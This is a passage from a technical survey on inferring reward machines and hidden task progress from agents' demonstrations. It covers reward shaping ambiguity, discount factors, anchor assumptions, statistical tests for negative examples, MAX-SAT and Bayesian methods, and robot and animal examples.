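This average changes when P changes, even if the machine stays the same. Cao and colleagues note that rewards that depend on the next state reduce to rewards on states and actions for a fixed MDP, but here the MDP changes. The theorem therefore does not, in general, apply to one machine in two environments with different transition probabilities.

We could try to fix this by delaying each reward by one step and storing the previous node in the state. The current state would then determine the reward, which would no longer depend on P, but the theorem's condition would fail. Let w and w̃ both equal φ of the stored node. In both environments, the node stored at the next step is the present node, whatever the agent does next. So with equal discount factors, the two sides of the equation are identical even if φ is not constant.

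No method can remove node shaping by changing the dynamics, because such shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Observing the agent in more corridors therefore wouldn't reveal whether it values L or R.

A second environment can still remove ambiguity beyond node shaping. In the version with compulsory steps from L and R to M, four dimensions were free. If we also observed the agent in the ordinary three cells, where it can stay at L, we could rule out the machine that gives an extra reward of 5 for leaving L. The two dimensions of node shaping would remain.

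Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a related result from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, a recovered reward transfers to new environments even when it is not fully identified. Node shaping is a case where transfer works without identification, because it leaves predictions for new dynamics correct.

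### Changing how much the future counts

A second discount factor is more useful. If the transition probabilities stay the same, the average reward f does too, and Cao and colleagues' theorem applies. The three cells meet the theorem's condition, so the policies at two different discount factors determine all six rewards up to a common constant.

To see why, suppose the observer builds a shaped machine with γ = 0.9 and then uses it for an agent whose discount factor is γ̃. The shaping term splits into two parts:

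γφ(u′) − φ(u) = [ γ̃φ(u′) − φ(u) ] + (γ − γ̃)φ(u′),

where u′ is the next node. The part in brackets is correct shaping for the new discount factor and changes nothing. The rest acts as a real reward for entering or staying in nodes with high potential. With φ(u₁) = 1 and γ̃ = 0.5, it adds 0.4 for every step that ends in u₁.

The table compares the probabilities of stepping right, with λ = 1.

| Augmented state | Both machines, γ = 0.9 | Original, γ = 0.5 | φ(u₁) = 1, γ = 0.5 |
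|---|---|---|---|
| (M, u₀) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| (L, u₁) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| (M, u₁) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| (R, u₀) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

At (M, u₁), a less patient agent should go right more often than before under the original machine, but less often under the shaped one. With φ(u₁) = 2, the difference is even greater. A classical agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would then go to L once and never return to R, because losing 0.2 per step is better for it than losing 1 now to gain 1.8 two steps later. Under the original machine, the same agent would keep patrolling.

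The two discount factors have to be far apart. If they are 0.9 and 0.89, the extra reward for being in u₁ is only 0.01, and small errors in the estimated policies would hide it. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the recovered reward is stable only if the system of equations is numerically well-conditioned.

A second discount factor also doesn't help for some machines. If the node changes in a fixed rotation whatever the agent does, the agent can't control any reward term that depends only on the node, so such terms don't affect its behaviour at any discount factor.

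Assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead an observer to recover the wrong rewards. Suppose the agent in the three cells has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.5 and sets the reward for reading M to zero to settle the free values. The rewards that reproduce the policy exactly are then 0.33 for reaching L in u₀, 0.52 for reaching R in u₁, −0.09 for reading L again in u₁ and −0.06 for reading R in u₀. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent values L for its own sake, when the agent goes there because it gives future rewards more weight than the observer assumed. The observer can't detect this error from the fit, because the fit is perfect.

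Many studies assume a value for the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known because identifying it from choices requires further assumptions or data. Rawat and Rust cite research on the conditions under which it can be identified, including a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

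### Deadlines and exits

Knowing the terminal reward, which the agent receives when the task ends, also restricts shaping. If an episode ends after T steps, shaping adds γᵀφ(u_T) − φ(u₀) to the total discounted reward, where u_T is the final node. The agent's actions affect u_T, so the first term can change its behaviour. Subtracting φ(u_T) from the terminal reward would cancel this term, but an observer can't make that change if the terminal reward is already known.

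For example, suppose the agent in the three cells has one move left and receives no reward afterwards. At (M, u₁), the original machine gives a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so the agent goes right with probability 0.73. The machine with φ(u₁) = 1 gives 0 for going right and −0.1 for going left, so the probability is 0.52. At (M, u₀), the probability of going right is 0.50 with the original machine and 0.29 with the other.

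Cao and colleagues proved that a known terminal reward is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. For a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can get from every state to every other and that its visits don't follow a fixed cycle. The four augmented states of the three cells satisfy both conditions, so an observer could identify the payments if the deadline were long enough. Their theorem generalises a result in *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* for deterministic environments with a terminal value of zero. The observer needs the agent's policy at each time step, which requires many episodes rather than one long recording.

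An experimenter can get a similar effect by ending trials at random. If each step is the last with some fixed probability, and the agent understands these odds and gains nothing after the trial ends, then it should act as if its discount factor were lower. An agent with γ = 0.9 whose trials continue after each step with probability 5/9 should behave like one with γ = 0.5. This does not contradict the result about changed dynamics, because the experimenter has also fixed the value of stopping at zero in every node.

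Letting the agent quit works for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction, where a reader's progress is the number of episodes read so far. A reader can stop at any point, and the researchers assume that stopping gives a reward of zero and leads to a state where nothing further happens. If the agent in the three cells could quit on the same terms, the machine with φ(u₁) = 1 would have to give it a reward of −1 for quitting in u₁. Requiring the reward for quitting to be zero in both nodes forces φ to be zero in both.

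### How economists choose a reward

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. In these models, each action also has a random payoff that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. If these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as a soft-optimal agent's, so the same rewards are compatible with them. This holds even though the person in the model doesn't value randomness.

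The usual solution is to choose an anchor action in each state and assume its reward is known, often zero. This adds one equation per state, as many as there are free values. The researcher uses the anchor's reward and its choice probability to compute the anchor's Q-value. The log-odds of the other actions then give their Q-values, and subtracting the discounted future value gives their rewards.

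van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor. In each state, they fix the average reward over actions drawn from some reference policy. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action, and another common choice makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The average can also come from data, if the researcher has separately recorded rewards for actions that follow the reference policy.

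Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but the recovered rewards are wrong and the predictions for a new environment may be too. In the three-cell example, it is correct to assume that a step left always has zero reward. Assuming instead that a step right always has zero reward gives a reward of 0.81 for stepping left from M in u₀, because that step leads to a reward of 1 two steps later. It also gives −0.19 for stepping left from M in u₁ and −0.09 for staying at L in u₁.

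The last two moves both have label L in u₁, so no reward machine with this memory can give them different rewards. An observer who trusted the memory could therefore reject the anchor. Ordinary anchor assumptions are untestable because there are exactly as many of them as free values. Here there are four assumptions for only two free dimensions, so a contradiction is possible.

With a reward machine, one known reward per node can be enough. Suppose that waiting has zero reward, so reading M gives zero reward in both nodes. The shaping terms for those moves are −0.1φ(u₀) and −0.1φ(u₁), so both potentials must be zero, and only the original machine remains. Whether this assumption holds depends on the agent. It would fail for a delivery robot whose battery drains at every step, and the observer would then mistake the penalty for delay for a larger reward for finishing.

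### Preferring simple rewards

If none of the reward's values are known, the observer can choose the simplest reward compatible with the policy. The 2025 paper by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay does this for rewards that vary over time in a task of fixed length. One version finds the reward that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as a constant reward can explain the policy within it, then starting a new one. The values at the start of each interval serve as the terminal values for the interval before it. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and gives the fewest changes possible. The other version looks for a reward that combines as few features as possible, and the features don't have to be specified in advance.

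Their changes happen at fixed times, whereas a reward machine changes node when an event occurs, so the method does not apply directly. We can adapt the idea by minimising the number of non-zero rewards in the machine. In the three-cell example, the original machine has one non-zero reward. Any shaping makes at least two of the rewards for waiting non-zero, so the original is the unique simplest choice. But the rule would still select the original machine if the agent's true reward were positive for reaching L and then negative until it reached R, and that answer would be wrong.

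Adversarial IRL, where one network learns the reward by telling demonstrations apart from the learner's own behaviour, commonly makes another structural assumption, that the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust explain that a 2018 method of this kind, by Fu and colleagues, separates the reward from a learned shaping term. Its guarantee requires this assumption and deterministic dynamics. In the three cells, the reward for arriving at (R, u₀) is 1 if the agent was in u₁ and 0 if it was in u₀, so the reward isn't a function of the augmented state. Storing the previous node fixes this, but it brings back the free function of the node, as in the attempt to use two environments.

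### When the choice matters

An observer who keeps the whole machine and the same discount factor can use any of the shaped versions to predict behaviour. All of them give the same predictions in new environments with the same labels, for agents with different degrees of randomness, and when some actions are removed. They also give the same difference in value between any two policies from a given start. This is enough for many practical uses, such as training a robot to do the demonstrated task in a different building.

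A reward defined on nodes and labels is safer to transfer than one defined on augmented states and actions, because the latter incorporates the old transition probabilities. In the three cells, the node-and-label form removes exactly the two free dimensions whose effect on behaviour depends on those probabilities.

The recovered rewards are less reliable for explaining behavior. The agent is rewarded for reaching L in some compatible machines but not in others, so a researcher can't use the recovered rewards to tell which stage of the task an animal enjoys. The researcher also can't use them to compare how much two agents gain from the task, because shaping changes the total reward from the initial node by −φ(u₀), which can be any number.

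Combining rewards is sometimes safe. If the observer adds a penalty for noise to the recovered reward, the shaping terms still cancel, and every version has the same best policy. But if the observer first rescales the rewards so that the largest is 1, the versions no longer match. The original machine doesn't change, while the rewards of the machine with φ(u₁) = 2 are divided by 1.8, so the patrol counts for only 56% as much against the same penalty.

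Splitting a machine into separate tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer reuses only the first stage of the patrol, as a task that ends when the robot reaches L. The original machine gives no reward for this, so the robot has no incentive to go there. The version with φ(u₁) = 1 gives a reward of 0.9. To use a stage separately, the engineer has to decide how much reward to give for finishing it, and can't work that out from demonstrations of the whole patrol. Asking people to compare partial attempts might help, as a later section discusses.

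## Working from a finite set of demonstrations

So far the observer has known the history policy exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, the observer has to estimate it by counting, and two estimates are rarely equal, even when the true probabilities are. Suppose the observer in the three-cell example records 50 visits to M after "L, M" and 50 after "L, L, M". The agent goes right with probability 0.65 in both cases, but the two counts of right moves will be equal only about 8% of the time. An observer who treated every difference as a negative example would usually conclude, wrongly, that the two histories lead to different nodes.

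No two-node memory can separate these histories and also meet the true constraints, so the search would move on to three nodes and return a memory with an invented stage for bumping into the wall. If the observer also required non-stuttering, no memory of any size would fit. Missing a real negative example does less harm, because the true memory still meets all the constraints. However, wrong memories may meet them too, including smaller ones that the search reaches first.

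### Counting actions after each history

Shehab and colleagues extended their method to demonstrations in the journal version of their 2025 paper. For each history σ and state s, let C(σ,s,a) be the number of times the agent chose action a in s after σ. The estimated history policy is the share of each action:

π̂(a|s,σ) = C(σ,s,a) / Σ_b C(σ,s,b).

If the agent is soft-optimal, every history that the environment allows will eventually recur, and the estimate converges to the true policy. But convergence can be very slow. A history is the whole sequence of labels since the start, so a demonstration can follow each history at most once. In the three cells, 1,000 demonstrations provide an average of 42 records for each of the 24 histories of length 4, but only 0.16 for each of the 6,144 histories of length 12. Some histories are much rarer than average because they require the agent to act against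 its preferences repeatedly.

An observer who knows that repeated labels don't matter can pool the visits after "L, M" and "L, L, M". Otherwise, the observer needs separate data for each history.

### Telling real differences from chance

To decide which differences are real, Shehab and colleagues use the L1 distance between two action distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the observer has n independent visits to a state after a given history, a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 limits the chance of a large error in the estimate:

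P( ‖π̂ − π‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|A| − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

where |A| is the number of actions. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of actions. Leaving out the empty set and the set of all actions, whose probabilities are always correct, there are 2^|A| − 2 sets to consider. For each one, the chance that the estimate is too high by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2), and adding these chances gives the bound.

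Suppose the agent has four actions and the estimated distributions after two histories are 0.8 apart. If the true distributions were the same, at least one estimate would have to be off by 0.4 or more. With ε = 0.4 and n visits after each history, the chance of this is at most

2 × 14 × exp(−0.08n).

For this to be at most α = 0.001, n must be at least 128, so the observer needs at least 128 visits to the same state after each history. With 120 visits, the chance of an error this large would be below 0.001 for each history separately but not for the two together.

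| Actions | Observed L1 distance | α | Visits needed after each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 128 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 2,048 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 312 |

A stricter α requires few extra visits, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Small differences in behaviour take many more visits to detect, since halving the distance quadruples the number. Rare histories also require more demonstrations. If one demonstration in a thousand visits the state after a given history, 128 visits take about 128,000 demonstrations.

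Shehab and colleagues describe the rule in terms of overlapping confidence intervals, where each "interval" is the region containing every distribution within L1 distance ε of the estimate. If two regions don't overlap, the observer can declare a negative example, and α limits how often it does so when the true distributions are equal. α is not the probability that the regions overlap, and an overlap is not evidence that the true distributions are equal. With four actions, ten visits per history and α = 0.001, each region has a radius of 1.43, so the regions always overlap because no two distributions are more than 2 apart.

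The value of α also applies to only one comparison, so an observer who makes a million comparisons could get many false negative examples. To search many histories safely, the observer can make the estimates accurate enough that, with probability 1 − α, all of them are within ε of the truth. For 10,000 combinations of state and history, the factor 2 in the calculation above becomes 10,000, which raises the requirement from 128 visits to 235. This guarantee covers every comparison among the 10,000 combinations, however the observer chooses the pairs to compare.

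The L1 bound is cautious and needs more visits than the likelihood-ratio test to reject equality. The three-cell agent went right on 33 of 50 visits after one history and 20 of 50 after the other, and the likelihood-ratio test rejected equality at the 1% level. At the same proportions, the L1 bound with α = 0.01 requires 178 visits per history. However, the L1 bound holds for any number of visits, while the likelihood-ratio test relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts.

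### Letting some constraints fail

A single false negative example can rule out the true memory, so Shehab and colleagues replace the SAT problem with a weighted MAX-SAT problem, in which the solver may violate some constraints at a cost. The constraints that make the transitions a function stay hard, meaning that every solution must meet them. The negative examples become soft. If example i has weight wᵢ, and zᵢ is 1 when a memory sends both of its histories to the same node and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

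Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ.

The three-cell example shows why this can work. Fifteen histories of up to four labels end at M. The agent last touched L in seven of them and not in the other eight, which gives 7 × 8 = 56 true negative examples. Suppose chance adds a false one between "L, M" and "L, L, M", and all 57 have weight 1. The actual memory violates only the false example. Any two-node memory that groups the histories differently, even by one history, violates at least seven true ones. The negative examples that were redundant when the policy was known exactly now keep the false example from changing which two-node memory fits best.

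This protection is weaker when errors occur together. If the estimate after "L, L, M" is far off, the observer may get a false negative example from every comparison with another history that leads to the same node. The error may also hide real differences between "L, L, M" and the histories that lead to the other node. Giving more weight to pairs with more visits would help, because their estimates are less likely to be far off.

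Soft constraints also make it harder to choose the number of nodes. With plain SAT, the observer can stop at the first size that satisfies every constraint, but MAX-SAT has a solution at every size. With the 57 examples above, the best one-node memory violates 57, the best two-node memory violates one, and the best three-node memory violates none, because it uses the extra node to fit the false example. The observer has to decide whether removing one violation justifies adding a node.

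*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* handles a similar trade-off by penalising complexity. Its method minimises the length of the logic program that describes the reward machine plus the penalties for examples the program fails to explain. The program must explain any example with an infinite penalty. Unlike an observer in IRL, the learner also sees whether each attempt reached the goal, hit a dead end or was unfinished.

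### A robotic arm

Shehab and colleagues tested MAX-SAT on a simulated two-joint robotic arm that has to visit three target poses. At each step, the arm applies one of five torques at each joint, giving 25 possible actions. They trained it for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The training episodes started from random positions and speeds, because an arm trained only from nearly straight positions performed poorly.

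The arm's state is continuous, so the researchers divided each joint angle into bins of 10° and each angular velocity into bins of 0.25 radians per second, giving about 17.4 million states. Because the arm might act differently at slightly different positions within the same bin, they always sampled the action as if the arm were at the bin's centre. In a recording of a real robot, the observer couldn't make this correction, so the effects of these differences could be mistaken for memory.

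They collected 1 million trajectories. They checked the inferred negative examples against the known true machine and found false-positive rates between 1.36% and 1.90%. Those errors left plain SAT with no solution. MAX-SAT found four solutions, made up of two distinct memories, each with two ways of naming its nodes.

Two memories remain because none of the negative examples that MAX-SAT kept distinguishes them. To separate them, the observer would need a history that leads to different nodes in the two memories, followed by enough visits to a state where those nodes imply different actions. A trained arm tends to head for its next target, so it probably rarely passes through the poses out of order. MAX-SAT can discard false constraints, but it can't add the ones that such out-of-order histories would provide.

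### Stacking blocks from demonstrations

Missing constraints were also the main problem in the simulated block tasks. Shehab and colleagues generated 20-step demonstrations of the task where a robot builds configurations a, b and c in order, and applied the confidence rule with α = 0.05.

| Demonstrations | Negative examples found | Memories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
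| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two are the true memory under its two possible namings. Between 5,000 and 100,000 demonstrations, the number of negative examples grew more than sixfold but ruled nothing out, because none of the new examples involved the one transition still in doubt. When a robot that has reached the third node sees configuration a again, it stays there in the true memory but goes back to the second node in the rival memory. The observer can reject the rival only after seeing enough robots return to a at that stage and then continue.

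In the harder version, where the robot must avoid a bad configuration, the number of negative examples rose from 24 with 100 demonstrations to 4,771 with a million, but two distinct memories remained. The number of negative examples is therefore a poor measure of how well the data determine the memory.

### Imperfect demonstrators

Finding the memory doesn't require soft optimality, so the agent can be bad at its task. An agent that takes the wrong turn 30% of the time still produces valid negative examples, as long as its error rate is the same every time it is in the same state and node. The robotic arm, for instance, learned its policy by trial and error, and that policy may not be exactly soft-optimal.

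Forgetting causes more trouble than clumsiness. Suppose an agent in the three cells goes left from M with probability 0.9 in u₀ and 0.1 in u₁, but each time it reads L in u₀, it fails to register it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that its actions at L don't depend on whether it registered L. After "L, M", it is in u₁ with probability 0.9 and goes left with probability 0.18. After "L, L, M", it has had two chances to register L, so it goes left with probability 0.108. Each further L lowers this probability slightly more. These are real differences in the agent's behavior, and no finite deterministic memory can reproduce all of them.

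More data makes this problem worse. With a few hundred visits per history, the confidence rule would not detect the difference between 0.18 and 0.108 and would accept two nodes. At α = 0.001, about 3,200 visits per history would be enough to detect the difference, and the rule would then require another node. An observer who wants a simple account of the task could ignore differences below a chosen size, even when they are statistically significant.

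Pooling people who do a task in different orders can also add false stages, for the same reason that mixing two demonstrators at M made their choices seem to depend on history. Suppose half the demonstrators prefer to patrol the four rooms clockwise and half anticlockwise, and each follows their preference with probability 0.9 at every turn. In the pooled data, the chance that the next turn is clockwise is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one clockwise turn and 0.89 after two. The search would add memory to explain this apparent growing commitment to a direction, even though no demonstrator's preference changes. Fitting each person separately avoids this but leaves less data per machine.

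Recovering the reward requires much more from the demonstrator. The method assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability measures how much the agent values that action, so it treats any systematic mistake as a preference. An estimated probability of zero has no finite logarithm, so for their data on mice, discussed in a later section, Shehab and colleagues raised every probability to at least 0.05. As a result, an action the mouse never chose looks as attractive as one it chose on 5% of visits.

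Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assuming either soft optimality or an optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator k, the observer declares a limit εₖ on how far that person's expected return may fall below the best possible. A reward r is feasible if

max_d r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k,

where dₖ lists how often demonstrator k visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to one. The maximum is over the visit frequencies of all possible policies. Rewards are non-negative and sum to one, so that the limits have a fixed meaning. These conditions amount to a set of linear constraints, and each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible rewards.

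Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how well truly optimal behaviour would score under the feasible rewards. In the first, this behaviour is nearly optimal under every feasible reward if some mixture of the demonstrators' visit frequencies is close to the optimal frequencies and the declared limits are small. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but at least one demonstrator's behaviour must rule out each seriously wrong reward. Under a correct reward, that demonstrator must already be close to their declared limit, and changing to the wrong reward must raise the optimal agent's return by more than theirs, which pushes them over the limit. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which a maximum-entropy method keeps a fixed error, however small the error that the first guarantee allows for their own method.

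Both guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude the correct reward. We can see what this requires in the three-cell example by applying the method to augmented states, although Kim and colleagues consider only rewards on states and actions, with no progress memory. We put the whole reward on stepping right from M in u₁ and set γ = 0.9. Starting from M in u₀, the best patrol has a scaled return of 0.236, while someone who tosses a coin at M and never bumps into a wall has 0.107, a shortfall of 0.129. An observer who optimistically declared a limit of 0.05 on the coin-tosser's shortfall would reject the true reward.

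The observer needs a source for these limits, such as a separate test of skill, and loose limits leave many rewards feasible. A constant reward is always feasible, so Kim and colleagues add further criteria for choosing among the feasible rewards. Their approach could replace the soft-optimality assumption once the observer knows the memory, but it doesn't identify the memory. It also infers a single reward for all demonstrators, so it wouldn't suit people who want to do the task in different orders.

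### Checking the result

Outside a simulation, the observer can't compare the negative examples with the true machine, but can still estimate how often chance produces false ones. To do this, the observer randomly splits the visits to a state after a single history into two groups and applies the confidence rule as if the groups came from different histories. Both groups have the same true distribution, so every negative example found this way is false. If such examples are common, the visits are probably not independent, and a stricter α may not fix the problem.

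Varying α shows which stages depend on weak evidence. A node that appears at α = 0.05 but not at 0.001 may be due to chance, or it may be real but supported by too few visits. In the four-action example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the required number of visits from 80 to 128, so collecting about 60% more data would often be enough to tell which.

The observer should also vary the node limit and record the total weight of the violated examples at each limit. A large drop in this weight followed by small ones suggests that the later nodes only fit noise. If the number of solutions jumps when another node is allowed, as it did from one to more than 1,000 in the task with a bad configuration, the data hardly constrain that node.

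Listing all the solutions at each size is more informative than reporting the first one. After removing duplicates that differ only in node names, the observer can mark which transitions are the same in every solution. With 5,000 demonstrations of the stacking task, every transition is the same across solutions except the one for seeing a again in the third node. The observer can report the other transitions with some confidence and then ask for demonstrations that settle this one, such as demonstrations in which the blocks are put back into configuration a after the robot has built b.

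A memory should also predict behaviour after histories longer than those used to fit it. To test this, the observer sets aside some whole demonstrations, fits the memory and its action probabilities to short histories from the rest, and then runs the memory on the longer label sequences in the demonstrations set aside. Each long history may occur only once, but the memory assigns it to a node, so the observer can pool all visits to the same state and node and compare the actions taken there with the predicted probabilities.

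In the three-cell example, histories of up to three labels don't rule out a wrong memory that never returns to node 1 after the agent has touched L. This memory predicts that from then on, whenever the agent is at M, it goes right with probability 0.65. In longer histories, the agent at M actually goes right with probability 0.40 whenever it last touched R. Over 100 such visits, the wrong memory's log-likelihood averages about 13 lower than the true memory's, which is enough to reject it. The alternative memory in which M swaps the nodes would pass this test at any history length, so the observer should also test predictions in a different environment, such as the longer corridor.

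## Other models of hidden progress and how they compare

The SAT and MAX-SAT methods first search for a memory that meets the constraints, then attach rewards to it. Other researchers have assigned a probability to each complete reward machine, divided demonstrations into stages, or let the reward switch randomly among a few alternatives. These methods handle noisy data more easily, but none includes a proof that the data determine the hidden stages. Each relies on its own assumptions to choose among the explanations that fit the data.

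### Bayesian inference over reward machines

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) treats the unknown reward machine as a random quantity. The observer gives each machine a prior probability before seeing any data, then multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that machine would have acted as recorded. Progress is again a node of the machine. The observer must know the labels, the transition probabilities, the number of nodes n and the finite set of values that a reward can take.

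To compute the likelihood of a machine R, the observer builds its product MDP and runs each recorded label history through R to find the node. If the agent chose action aᵢ in state sᵢ after history σᵢ, the likelihood is proportional to the product, over all recorded choices, of

exp(β Q(sᵢ,σᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(sᵢ,σᵢ,b)).

A larger β makes the agent pick the best action more reliably, and Topper and colleagues set it to 50. Their agent differs slightly from a soft-optimal one, because they compute Q as if the agent will make no more mistakes after the current action.

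The prior favours machines in which few moves give a reward or change the node. Each move has probability 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leaving the node unchanged. The other rewards share the remaining 1/4 equally, and the other nodes share the remaining 2/5 equally. A machine's prior probability is proportional to the product of these probabilities over all its moves.

For example, suppose there are three nodes and two possible reward values. A move that gives zero reward and leaves the node unchanged contributes 3/4 × 3/5 = 0.45 to the product. A move that gives the other reward and leads to a particular other node contributes only 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05.

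There are too many machines to score them all, so the method uses simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective as it goes on. It starts from a random machine R₁ and repeatedly proposes a new one, R₂, by changing a few rewards and transitions. It moves to R₂ with probability

min( 1, [P(D|R₂)/P(D|R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂)/P(R₁) ),

where D is the data and T is a temperature that falls during the search. A high temperature lets the search leave a machine that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers apply the temperature only to the likelihood. With β at 50, the likelihood ratios are so extreme that the prior would otherwise have no influence.

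The search returns the machine with the best score at the lowest temperature. This isn't the most probable machine under Bayes' rule, because the score gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule would. In the first task below, the lowest temperature was 200, so 25,000 recorded choices counted only as much as 125 normally would.

| Task | Nodes | Recorded choices | Machines proposed | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
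|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

All three tasks use small grids, and the researchers kept the best of three searches for each. The learner can beat the expert because the expert makes random mistakes, while the learner fully optimises the recovered reward. In the coffee task, the search found exactly the right machine. With two kinds of coffee, it found the correct rewards, 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak, but the machine had one error: stepping on a decoration with strong coffee led to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task.

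The recharging task shows the limits of judging a recovered machine by how much reward the learner earns. The agent must reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry itself on a towel first. The recovered machine wrongly rewards the agent for recharging while wet. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the mistake lowered the machine's likelihood only slightly, and the learner still scored 1.0 because its best route avoids water.

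Topper and colleagues report in their abstract that their method compares favourably with an existing one that learns only binary rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published that earlier method in 2017. It first works out how every pair of candidate tasks is related, and it had handled 930 candidates. The grids in the newer study allow millions of reward machines and therefore trillions of pairs. Topper and colleagues estimated that working through these pairs would take weeks or months, and they did not run the earlier method. They show that their method covers more rewards and more candidates, but not that it is more accurate.

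### What a prior adds

A prior can rank machines that no behaviour could distinguish. In the three-cell example, with possible rewards of −1, −0.1, 0, 0.9 and 1, the original machine has five moves that give zero reward and four that leave the node unchanged. The shaped version with φ(u₁) = 1 has the same transitions but only three moves that give zero reward. Each zero in place of a non-zero reward multiplies the prior by 0.75/(0.25/4) = 12, so the original's prior is 12² = 144 times higher than the shaped version's. The alternative memory, in which M swaps the nodes, has four moves that give zero reward and two that leave the node unchanged, and the original's prior is 27 times higher.

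When γ = 0.9, each record has the same likelihood under all three machines. The ratios therefore remain 144 and 27 even after a million demonstrations, and they would be the same if the agent had the shaped machine. If an observer reported a 96% posterior probability for the original machine, that figure would come entirely from the prior.

The list of allowed rewards can have an even stronger effect. If the observer allows only 0 and 1, this rules out both rivals and leaves only the original. This restriction is reasonable when an engineer has designed the rewards and the observer knows the possible values. With an animal, the observer would assume away most of the ambiguity described earlier.

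Unlike the SAT method, the Bayesian method also doesn't separate memory from reward. Its likelihood depends on Q, so a wrong assumption about how the agent plans can change which memory scores highest. However, the observer needs no threshold for deciding which differences in behaviour are real, because small samples give flatter likelihoods.

### Cutting demonstrations into stages

An older approach looks for stages in the agent's movement. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, assume that a robot's motion follows one simple, roughly linear rule within each stage and changes to another rule between stages. Their method, hierarchical IRL, has four steps:

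1. Describe each moment of a demonstration by numerical features, such as position and speed.
2. Group short windows of movement that follow similar rules, and mark the points where a demonstration passes from one group to another.
3. Cluster the marked points across demonstrations. Each cluster becomes a sub-goal, a region that the agent must reach.
4. Add to the state a list of zeros and ones that records which sub-goals the agent has reached, and run ordinary IRL on the enlarged state.

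A sub-goal counts only if the agent has already reached the one before it, so a list of k sub-goals can take k + 1 values and works like a reward machine whose nodes form a chain. Entries never return to zero, so this memory suits a task that ends, such as parking a car, but can't represent a repeating patrol.

The early experiments measured how quickly a robot could learn from the recovered rewards, but did not test whether the stages were correct. In simulated parallel parking, the method found two intermediate sub-goals from five demonstrations. After 1,250 practice episodes, the learner parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without stages. When the researchers hid the car's velocity, the learner succeeded 86% of the time after 2,000 episodes, compared with less than 10% for the baseline. Here the stages helped by substituting for the missing velocity. They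 served as memory of the state of the world, as in Wu and colleagues' key example, and don't show that the reward depended on progress.

Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks in which their method does badly. In a maze with only one route to the goal, ordinary IRL already reveals the route, and adding stages made learning 60% slower. In a pinball game, the ball changes direction at every collision, so the method treated collisions as the ends of stages. The learner's best score was still higher than with ordinary IRL, 0.72 against 0.42, but it scored lower over training as a whole.

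False stages can do more harm when the order matters. If the list includes a sub-goal that the task doesn't require, an agent that skips it gets no credit for any later sub-goal. A method that relies on changes in movement can also miss a real stage if the agent completes it without changing how it moves. For example, a courier's motion may not change when he picks up a parcel while walking straight down a corridor. Negative examples avoid both errors because they don't rely on changes in movement. A turn around an obstacle doesn't produce a negative example if the agent always turns there.

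### Rewards that switch at random

Animals often change what they are doing when no recorded event explains the change. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) give the agent several reward functions and assume that it follows one at a time. We call the one it is currently following its mode. At each step, an agent in mode i changes to mode j with a fixed probability Λᵢⱼ, regardless of where it is or what it has just done.

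The observer of a reward machine can compute the node from the labels, but the observer of a switching agent has to infer the mode from its actions. Suppose a thirsty mouse moves towards a water port with probability 0.9 and a tired one with probability 0.1. At each step, a thirsty mouse becomes tired with probability 0.1 and stays tired. If we know that the mouse was thirsty a moment ago, there is a 0.9 chance that it still is. If it now moves away from the port, this falls to

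(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

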